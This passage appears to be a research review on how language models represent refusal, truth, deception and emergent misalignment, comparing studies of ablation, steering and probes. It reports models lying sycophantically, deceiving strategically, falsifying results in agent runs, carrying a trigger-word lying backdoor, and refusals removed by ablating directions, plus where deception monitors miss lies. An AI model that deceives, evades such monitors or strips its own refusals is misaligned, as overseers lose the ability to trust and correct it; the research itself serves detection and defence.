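Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and measured how many refusals disappeared across a common pool of test prompts. They also tried a mixed direction, computed from refused requests of all 11 kinds. These are some of the results:

| Direction computed from | Refusals removed in Gemma (%) | In Llama (%) | In Qwen (%) |
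|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Requests for help with crimes | 14.1 | 39.1 | 48.3 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.0 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.4 | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Over-refusal test | 4.0 | 32.9 | 73.5 |
| All 11 kinds together | 81.1 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

Ablating the mixed direction removed most refusals, so the refusals in this pool largely depend on something they share. If the 11 kinds of refusal had fully separate routes, the ablation should have failed, as it did in the earlier model with separate routes for weapons and fraud. Ablating the average of the two directions in that model stopped no refusals.

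The same idea can explain why most of the individual directions failed. Suppose harmless requests are at zero, and each kind of refused request adds one unit along a shared direction and one unit along its own direction, with all these directions at right angles. The differences of means for any two kinds then have a cosine of 0.5. Ablating one kind's difference of means removes the whole shared component from requests of that kind but only half of it from requests of other kinds, which may leave enough to cause a refusal. Ablating the average over all 11 kinds removes the whole shared component from every refused request.

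However, Joad and colleagues write that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while refusal rates for the sets unrelated to safety stayed at roughly 30–50%. But ablating the same direction removed only 2–14% of refusals in the common pool. Both results can be true only if safety requests were a small part of that pool or the two tests differed in some other important way.

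To examine the directions in more detail, the researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma and Llama. For each kind of refusal, they selected the ten features that were active much more often on refused requests than on answered ones. Adding the average of those features' directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, much as adding the differences of means had. Adding randomly chosen features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

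Some of the selected features appeared for many kinds of refusal, and others for only one or a few. Joad and colleagues describe the first group as a reusable core and the second as a tail that shapes style and subject matter. For example, a tail feature might accompany professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues also rebuilt the difference-of-means directions from refusal features, and the rebuilt directions had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. They take this as a sign that the directions share features. But each direction was compared with features selected for that same kind of refusal, so the similarities don't show any sharing. The overlap between the selected sets is better evidence, though it is mainly about which features are active together. Joad and colleagues say they use their interventions to test relevance, not to establish causal mediation.

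### Refusing harmless requests

A developer may want to reduce over-refusal without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Moving the refusal threshold can't achieve this if over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests depend on the same signal. In Qwen, ablating the over-refusal direction removed 73.5% of refusals in the common pool, more than ablating any other direction from a single kind of request. In Gemma, it removed only 4%. It therefore seems that models differ in how far over-refusal has its own direction or subspace, or at least that the results differ between these ways of computing it.

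Wollschläger and colleagues found that the choice of direction can also affect over-refusal. They added either the difference of means or an optimised direction to Gemma 2 2B at a range of strengths. At any given rate of refusing harmless requests, the optimised direction made the model refuse at least as many harmful ones, and often more. If refusal depended on a fixed threshold along a single axis, every direction would give the same trade-off. The claim that one direction controls refusal is therefore an approximation, and moderate strengths are the best place to look for its errors.

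### How many dimensions does steering need?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal, rather than how many can control it. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality, t, as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to reliably produce and suppress the behaviour. Adding dimensions should improve control up to t and make little difference beyond it. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended behaviour.

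The study tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compares refusals of harmful requests with what it calls refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear physics.

For refusals of harmful requests, a single dimension had nearly the maximum effect when added, and ablating it suppressed refusals even when the prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found. But the same subspaces had little effect on refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything.

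Even five dimensions were not enough to control these general refusals. In Llama, ablation had little effect on any of the four kinds of test prompt, although the effect of addition stopped improving after three dimensions. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made many replies incoherent, which suggests the subspace contained information the model needs for other purposes.

Wang and colleagues extracted the subspaces for safety refusals and general refusals from different material, so it would be premature to conclude that general refusal has more than five dimensions. For safety refusals, they compared activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had replied. For general refusals, they compared activations at the last token of finished replies that refused or answered the same harmless question. An activation at the end of a refusal may reflect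 the text the model has just written more than the signal that led it to refuse.

The comparison therefore changes both the type of refusal and the method of extraction. A fairer test would use the same harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse, and take the activations just before the reply. If one dimension then worked, the earlier failure would have come from where the activations were taken, not from a need for more dimensions.

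The count also depends on which layers are ablated and how the subspaces are extracted. Wang and colleagues ablated only the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated all of them. Later layers can rebuild what an earlier ablation removes. Wang and colleagues extracted subspaces in three ways, and only principal component analysis failed to control safety refusals in Llama. This method subtracts the average difference between the pairs before computing directions, so it can discard the signal that a difference of means captures.

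Wang and colleagues take the success of several extraction methods as a sign that distinct directions can control refusal about equally well. That would agree with the work on cones, but different methods can also return nearly the same direction. The cosine similarities between the directions would be better evidence than the number of methods that succeed.

### Enough for control, but not the whole mechanism

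Most of these findings can be true together. Wang and colleagues report that an intervention needs only one dimension, while Wollschläger and colleagues report that up to five dimensions contain directions that each work alone. These counts can differ, as in the two-number example, where the first is one and the second is two.

One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. A direction that stops nearly all refusals of one type of harmful request may still leave the model refusing incomplete requests, or refusing in response to an instruction. Different kinds of refusal can also have different directions and still depend on a shared component, as the mixed direction suggests. The claim by Arditi and colleagues holds in a narrower form: for refusals of plainly harmful requests in the models they tested, one well-chosen direction is enough to turn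 most refusals off and to turn refusal on.

Estimates of even this effect differ widely. Wollschläger and colleagues used the procedure of Arditi and colleagues to choose a difference-of-means direction in Gemma 2 9B. When they ablated it, a judge model's score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.3 to 79.1 out of 100. Joad and colleagues ablated a general safety direction in the same model and removed 1.8% of refusals. In Llama-3 8B, they used the same layer and token position as Arditi and colleagues but removed only 14.1% of refusals, while the earlier study had removed almost all. The mixture of test prompts may explain much of the difference, and so may the choice of training prompts. Testing both directions on both sets of test prompts would show which matters more.

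Researchers also disagree on whether the many refusal directions reflect several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues argue that they do, a view favoured by the independent directions. Joad and colleagues see the directions as different combinations of shared features that steering reduces to one control, which the mixed direction favours. Both views would be partly right if a model had several early signals that feed into one later decision. Earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions fits this possibility.

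It is also unclear what the original direction represents. It exists in base models, which suggests that it represents harm and that chat training later connected it to refusal. But Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others showing that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, so the direction might have been connected to refusal before chat training. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need requests that a base model identifies as harmful but still answers, and requests that it refuses for reasons unrelated to harm.

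## Truth and deception

Truth was one of the first concepts that researchers claimed language models represent as a single direction. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark recorded activations on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A linear probe trained on statements about one topic could also separate true from false statements on other topics.

They then ran a causal test, exchanging activations between prompts to find the layers and token positions that affected the model's judgement of a statement. Adding the truth direction there made the model treat false statements as true, and subtracting it did the reverse. Using the difference of means as the direction had a larger effect than using the weights of a trained probe, which agrees with later comparisons of probing and steering.

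This shows that the direction can control how a model judges a statement in its prompt. But when a model lies, it writes the false statement itself. Anyone who uses a truth direction to catch lies assumes that the model's activations represent false claims it writes the same way as false claims it reads.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure by describing truth with two directions instead of one. The first direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The second also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement is negated.

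A two-number example shows how this misleads a probe:

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (a, b) |
| Paris is in Australia | False | (−a, −b) |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | (a, −b) |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−a, b) |

The difference of means on the affirmative statements is (2a, 2b). Its dot product with a true negated statement is 2(a² − b²), and with a false one it is 2(b² − a²). The probe therefore still works if a is larger than b, but gets every negated statement backwards if b is larger. Training on both kinds of statement fixes this, because the second number averages to zero and the difference of means becomes (2a, 0).

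In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, one at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

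The sizes of the two components change across layers, as expected from the example. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounts for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the computation, not a lasting feature of how models represent truth.

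They also say that the early probes mainly capture polarity (whether a sentence is negated), which can't be quite right. A probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated statements the same score, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5. In the example, the second number is b whenever the city and country match and −b whenever they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The early layers may therefore encode whether Paris goes with France, and later layers may combine that with the negation.

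Other changes to the task also weakened the probes. A probe trained on statements that count how many of five cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.82 on such statements, but a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on them. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the direction of a newly trained probe almost orthogonal to the original probe's. Yet a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, so some of the signal generalizes. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' outputs, so these results show only what a probe can decode.

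### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. They created statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

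The same probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the second answer counted as a lie. In the other kind, the model was asked to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements broke the user's expectation and counted as lies. A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising because the training labels marked true statements as lies.

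A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on narrow data fails to find it.

But such a probe could be adding up separate signals. Suppose factual statements have the activation (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while replies to users have (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe trained on one dataset can't separate the examples in the other. A probe trained on both datasets learns the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false statements and honest from sycophantic replies, although this model has no single variable for truth. Ying and colleagues consider this explanation themselves.

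They also found that ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained only 56% of the variation in transfer scores, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary explained 98%. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can be nearly orthogonal because they differ along directions that hardly affect either probe's scores. This weakens the argument that a low cosine similarity between two probes means truth has separate representations.

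Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of untruth. Probes trained on the definitional, factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

To run a causal test, Ying and colleagues first had to separate the directions. They used iterative nullspace projection to find and remove the directions shared by all the datasets, then those shared by only some. Probes trained on what was left worked on their own dataset but did little better than guessing on the others.

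They then added each direction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. On average, the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. On the tenth of questions where the model was already most confident, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11, respectively.

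Not every specific direction helped, and the one for sycophancy did more harm than the general direction. The directions that helped made the wrong answer less probable but left the correct answer's probability unchanged. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest because they shift the model's confidence but don't reliably change its answers.

They suggest that the general direction may be good for monitoring but play no part in how the model produces truthful answers. Their numbers don't establish that it plays no part, because the general direction changed the output at least as much as the specific ones did, but it pushed the output the wrong way. In the two-number model, adding (1, 1) would also disturb the sycophancy signal, which could make answers to purely factual questions worse. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

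The test also adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't carry information about which answer is correct. Swapping activations between true and false statements would avoid this problem.

### When truth and obedience coincide

Results for deception probes vary widely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites one study in which probes detected strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. In another, the average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs, even though the training never targeted the probe. Jayabahu shows that the probe's training data alone can produce a score below 0.5, so such a score is not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth.

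In the demonstration game, the prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It replies with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to write.

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict one gives the same probe as training it to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

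Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so they still contained information about truth.

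The inversion did not occur in two other models, which failed to learn the game and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their conversations with allies still tracked the truth in conversations with rivals, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The labels therefore don't determine which signal a probe will follow.

Checking a probe on more ally conversations doesn't settle this either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. On rival conversations, probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe trained on a reference wording had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. Someone who saw only the retrained probes' results might conclude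 that the wording had changed how the model represents the truth.

Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The probe trained on both also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes in Gemma did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes copying less likely. But none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

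The ally-trained probe was the worse truth detector, but its direction did better in the causal tests. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction from the probe trained on both groups made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, at doses up to 1.35 times the typical activation length. In a Gemma model that Jayabahu instructed to deceive, the same kind of direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the true bit was 1. The ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the better detector's direction brought the share of truthful answers to 57%, but only at a dose of 2.18 times the typical length.

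One explanation is that the ally-trained probe tracks the answer the model is about to give, which is closer to the output. The tests can't confirm this, because they pushed every conversation the same way. A push that makes the model more likely to answer "1" raises the share of truthful answers when the bit is 1, even if the direction has nothing to do with truth. In the instructed Gemma model, steering along the better detector's direction left the share of truthful answers at zero when the bit was 0. The records of how Jayabahu fitted the saved directions are also incomplete, so the steering figures are less reliable than the argument about labels.

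### Steering towards and away from deception

Other researchers have steered with directions for deception itself, and their results range from almost complete control to none.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs in which the model presents the same fact either honestly or dishonestly. They tested it on school maths problems rewritten to sound harmful, with an instruction to answer harmful questions deceptively. An answer counted as dishonest if the model had solved the harmless version of the problem but got the rewritten one wrong. Adding the probe's direction to QwQ-32B lowered the share of dishonest answers to 5% or raised it to 96%, depending on the sign.

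The 5% is the more convincing figure because steering that merely damaged the model's arithmetic could also produce wrong answers, but it wouldn't make a model that was answering wrongly start answering correctly. A second test avoids this problem by having the model choose whether to sacrifice honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness. Steering could lower dishonesty by 22% or raise it by 27%. These tests show only that the direction can control dishonesty, although the paper describes it as causally mediating dishonesty.

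*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the opposite result, that deception is readable but not steerable. Probes trained on one family of models and tested on another reached a mean AUROC of 0.93. Because activations from different models have different coordinates, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations from 48 neutral prompts. Some of this transfer is fragile. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, a Qwen probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, perhaps because Phi-3 handles padding poorly.

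A list of 48 similarities can't be added to an activation, so the steering test used a different direction, the difference between the mean lying and mean honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nyoma added this direction while the model answered eight questions that it normally got right. A reply counted as a success only if it contained a plausible false answer, and none did at any layer or steering strength. The replies were incoherent, with "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". Subtracting the direction in eight cases where the model lied never restored the correct answer.

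Eight questions are too few to support a general conclusion. Even if the true success rate were 31%, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 5%. *Rift* also contains a small positive result. In a version of GPT-2 that Nyoma had trained to lie after a trigger word, steering towards honesty raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied the largest of the three models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used the best controls. In one setting, the prompt told the model to fabricate or omit information. In the other, it only gave the model a reason to deceive. For example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory, and reporting an injury will bring heavy fines.

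Luikham computed the differences in mean activation between deceptive and honest cases at the last prompt token, then added or subtracted them at layers 19 to 32. A judge model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores, with the range for six random directions in the last column.

| Prompt and intervention | Deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Random directions |
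|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to deceive, add | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Reason to deceive, add | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Reason to deceive, subtract | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Reason to deceive, subtract | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Told to be honest, add | Fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Told to be honest, add | Omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |
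| Told to deceive, subtract | Fabrication | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Told to deceive, subtract | Omission | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |

Every deception direction had an effect outside the random range, including when Luikham computed it in one setting and applied it in the other. The directions from instructed deception were stronger in six of the eight rows. Both exceptions were for omission when the model merely had a reason to deceive.

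The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so Luikham looked separately at the 29 scenarios where it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 28 of those replies honest (96.6%), and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 25 honest (86.2%). Random directions made 35% honest on average, so many of the fabrications were easy to disrupt.

For detection, by contrast, probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better. They were 98% accurate on instructed deception (with honest and deceptive cases counted equally). Probes trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception itself. Probes generally worked best on the tokens of the reply, whereas the best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate.

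A direction can steer well even if it is taken from a token position where almost nothing about the coming deception is decodable. In the instructed setting, the last token follows an explicit order to be honest or to deceive, so the difference of means there may mostly encode the order. Adding it to the activations on another prompt may work much like inserting the order. That would explain why Luikham found instructed directions so effective, but it would not mean that the model enters the same state when it deceives without an order.

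The geometry gives this reading some support. On reply tokens at layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. If the same holds in the slightly earlier layers that Luikham steered, two almost orthogonal directions can both produce deception.

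The three studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they differ in nearly everything that could matter:

| | Panfilov and colleagues | Nyoma | Luikham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 1.5 billion | 70 billion |
| Direction | Weights of a probe trained on stated facts | Difference of means between lies and honest answers | Difference of means at the last prompt token |
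| Success when inducing deception | Wrong answer to a solvable problem | A specific, plausible false answer | High score from a judge model |

Scoring alone could explain much of the gap between 96% and 0 of 8. Nyoma first counted a reply as a lie if the correct word was missing, and by that rule steering succeeded on all eight questions. Counting any wrong answer to a solvable maths problem is closer to this looser rule. Model size may also matter, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be poor at inventing a coherent lie under any circumstances. Nobody has run the same test across these sizes.

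On balance, the evidence supports the claim that some directions can control deceptive answers in larger models, at least on prompts like those tested. Luikham's random controls make this claim hard to dismiss. It is still unclear whether any of these directions mediates deception, because all three studies added or subtracted a fixed vector and none exchanged values between matched honest and deceptive runs.

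### Sarcasm, role-play and translation

A deception probe can also flag text that deceives nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on prompts they wrote to elicit false or deceptive-sounding sentences without any intention to mislead. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game of giving only wrong answers. In others, it spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant, recited a deceptive line as an actor in rehearsal, or translated one. All the replies were labeled "honest", yet the probes often flagged a large share of them. This suggests that the probes respond partly to false content or to the framing of a scene.

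von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models. The models answered each question once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of eight earlier probes failed to flag the characters' false answers. The failures were worse when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer tell them apart by the prompt alone.

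To find out what the probes were reading, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth runs against another property:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a false answer becomes more probable than the true one.
- The character's belief: the prompt says that the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
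- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer appears in round ones while the wrong answer follows the format.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. The compliance result shows that probes other researchers had proposed as lie detectors have the same kind of confusion that Jayabahu produced in the secret-bit game. A new probe passed all three tests. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflict with an instruction, so the compliance test is close to the task it was built for. The other two tests are therefore better evidence that it generalises.

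The two sets of stress tests count different probe outputs as correct. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's answers as a normal assistant, so the probe should flag a medieval physician's false claim about disease. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false claim as honest, so flagging it is a false alarm. A probe that responds to every falsehood would therefore pass the first set of tests and fail the second.

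Both definitions are valid. A developer who wants to protect users from false medical claims has reason to flag the physician, whatever led the model to write the claim, but one looking for a model that misleads its overseers needs a probe that ignores the physician. Before claiming that a direction represents deception, researchers have to specify which definition it should track, then test it on cases that separate falsehood, role-play, compliance and intent to mislead.

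Some probe failures may be easy to repair. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes for Gemma 3 models on honest and deceptive replies rewritten in eight styles, including slang, poetry and sarcasm. Kumar then retrained probes on four of the styles and tested them on the other four, which included sarcasm. According to Jayabahu, this retraining repaired the failures, so a narrow training set probably caused them.

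### What a detector is worth

A probe used only for detection should be compared with other detectors. On the rewritten maths problems, the probe that Panfilov and colleagues used for QwQ-32B scored 96% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed lies and false alarms. GPT-5 scored the same by reading the model's written reasoning and answer. The probe takes far less computation, but the deception here was visible in the text. The probes were much worse on smaller models, scoring 8% on one with 4 billion parameters.

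A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, tested a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. Longer runs are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a monitor uses the 2% threshold and flags a run whenever any turn crosses it, an honest run of 20 turns has a 33% chance of being flagged, assuming false alarms are independent.

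The same experiment separates detection from mechanism more clearly than any of the steering tests. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of Gemini's output, so the probe had no access to whatever led Gemini to falsify its results.

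## Emergent misalignment and evaluation awareness

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. If that dataset contains one narrow kind of harmful example, the model can start giving harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of harmful answers from these models as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

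### One direction for several fine-tunes

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they extracted the direction as a difference of means from a misaligned model's activations. Directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that these directions also suppressed misaligned behaviour across models.

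Suppressing misalignment in one model with a direction from another is stronger evidence than ablating a model's own direction, because a model's own direction can include anything that accompanies its misaligned answers. Suppose three numbers describe each answer: how misaligned it is, how much it sounds like a bad adviser, and how much it sounds like a bad programmer. Aligned answers have (0, 0, 0). Misaligned answers have (1, 2, 0) in models fine-tuned on medical or financial advice, and (1, 0, 2) in a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

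Ablating the medical model's direction turns (1, 2, 0) into (0, 0, 0), so the harmful answers stop whichever number causes them. Ablating the same direction also stops harmful answers in the financial model, which rules out a direction that is only about medicine, but not one that is mostly about giving advice. Testing the direction in the insecure-code model would help to distinguish the effect of the first number from that of the second.

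A failed transfer is harder to interpret. The medical and code directions both contain the misalignment number, but their cosine is only 0.2. Ablating the code direction in the medical model gives (0.8, 2, −0.4), which leaves most of the misalignment in place. Ablating the average of the two directions would remove the shared number completely, as with the mixed refusal direction, so it would be a fairer test of whether the models share anything.

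### Where the transfer fails

Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their datasets included bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as programming tasks with the same content.

| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
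|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The comparison between medical advice and the same advice written as code is the most informative, because only the format changed. It suggests that part of the high similarity between earlier directions arose because the datasets all looked like conversations. Changing the format also lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average across the datasets and models tested.

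Li and colleagues then tested ablation on the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, which gave coherent, misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before ablation. Ablating the model's own direction at layer 32 lowered the rate to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

This result is a counterexample to the idea that ablating a misalignment direction from one fine-tune will reduce misalignment in any other. The increase needs explaining, because removing a nearly orthogonal direction might be expected to do very little. The direction may encode something that normally suppresses harmful answers in the medical model. Or the ablation may have produced off-distribution activations, like the −0.4 in the example, where no ordinary answer has a negative third number. Ablating random directions at the same layer would show how often removing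 an arbitrary direction increases misalignment. The result covers only one model and one layer.

Li and colleagues instead propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer. For the advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code,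 where it wasn't strongly related to distance in this way.

### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

Fine-tunes of the same model might share a direction because they all build on something already in that model. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

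Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, medicine and sports, and kept four directions from each. The resulting four-dimensional persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.80), so overlap alone doesn't distinguish persona from style. But most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

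The causal tests used the subspace in three ways:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers (%) | With a random control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning | 27.7 → 0.0 | 27.7 → 27.5 |
| Add it to the model without any fine-tuning | 0.0 → 45.4 at the highest usable dose | No misalignment |
| Remove it from a model after harmful fine-tuning | About a third fewer | Almost no change |

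The drop to zero is less decisive than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with its score on that narrow task falling from 0.902 to 0. The subspace may link learning to give bad advice to broader misbehaviour, or removing it may have kept the model from learning to give the bad advice at all. Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment ratings, so anything that raised those ratings for all responses would also have lowered the narrow score.

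The third intervention is closest to the ablations used for refusal and deception, since it acts on a model that already misbehaves. It removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. So part of this model's misalignment depends on the subspace, and the rest either arises in other ways or remains because the intervention was too weak. Adding the subspace to the original model made it more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions. Like other steering results, this shows that the subspace can control the behaviour, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning normally acts through it.

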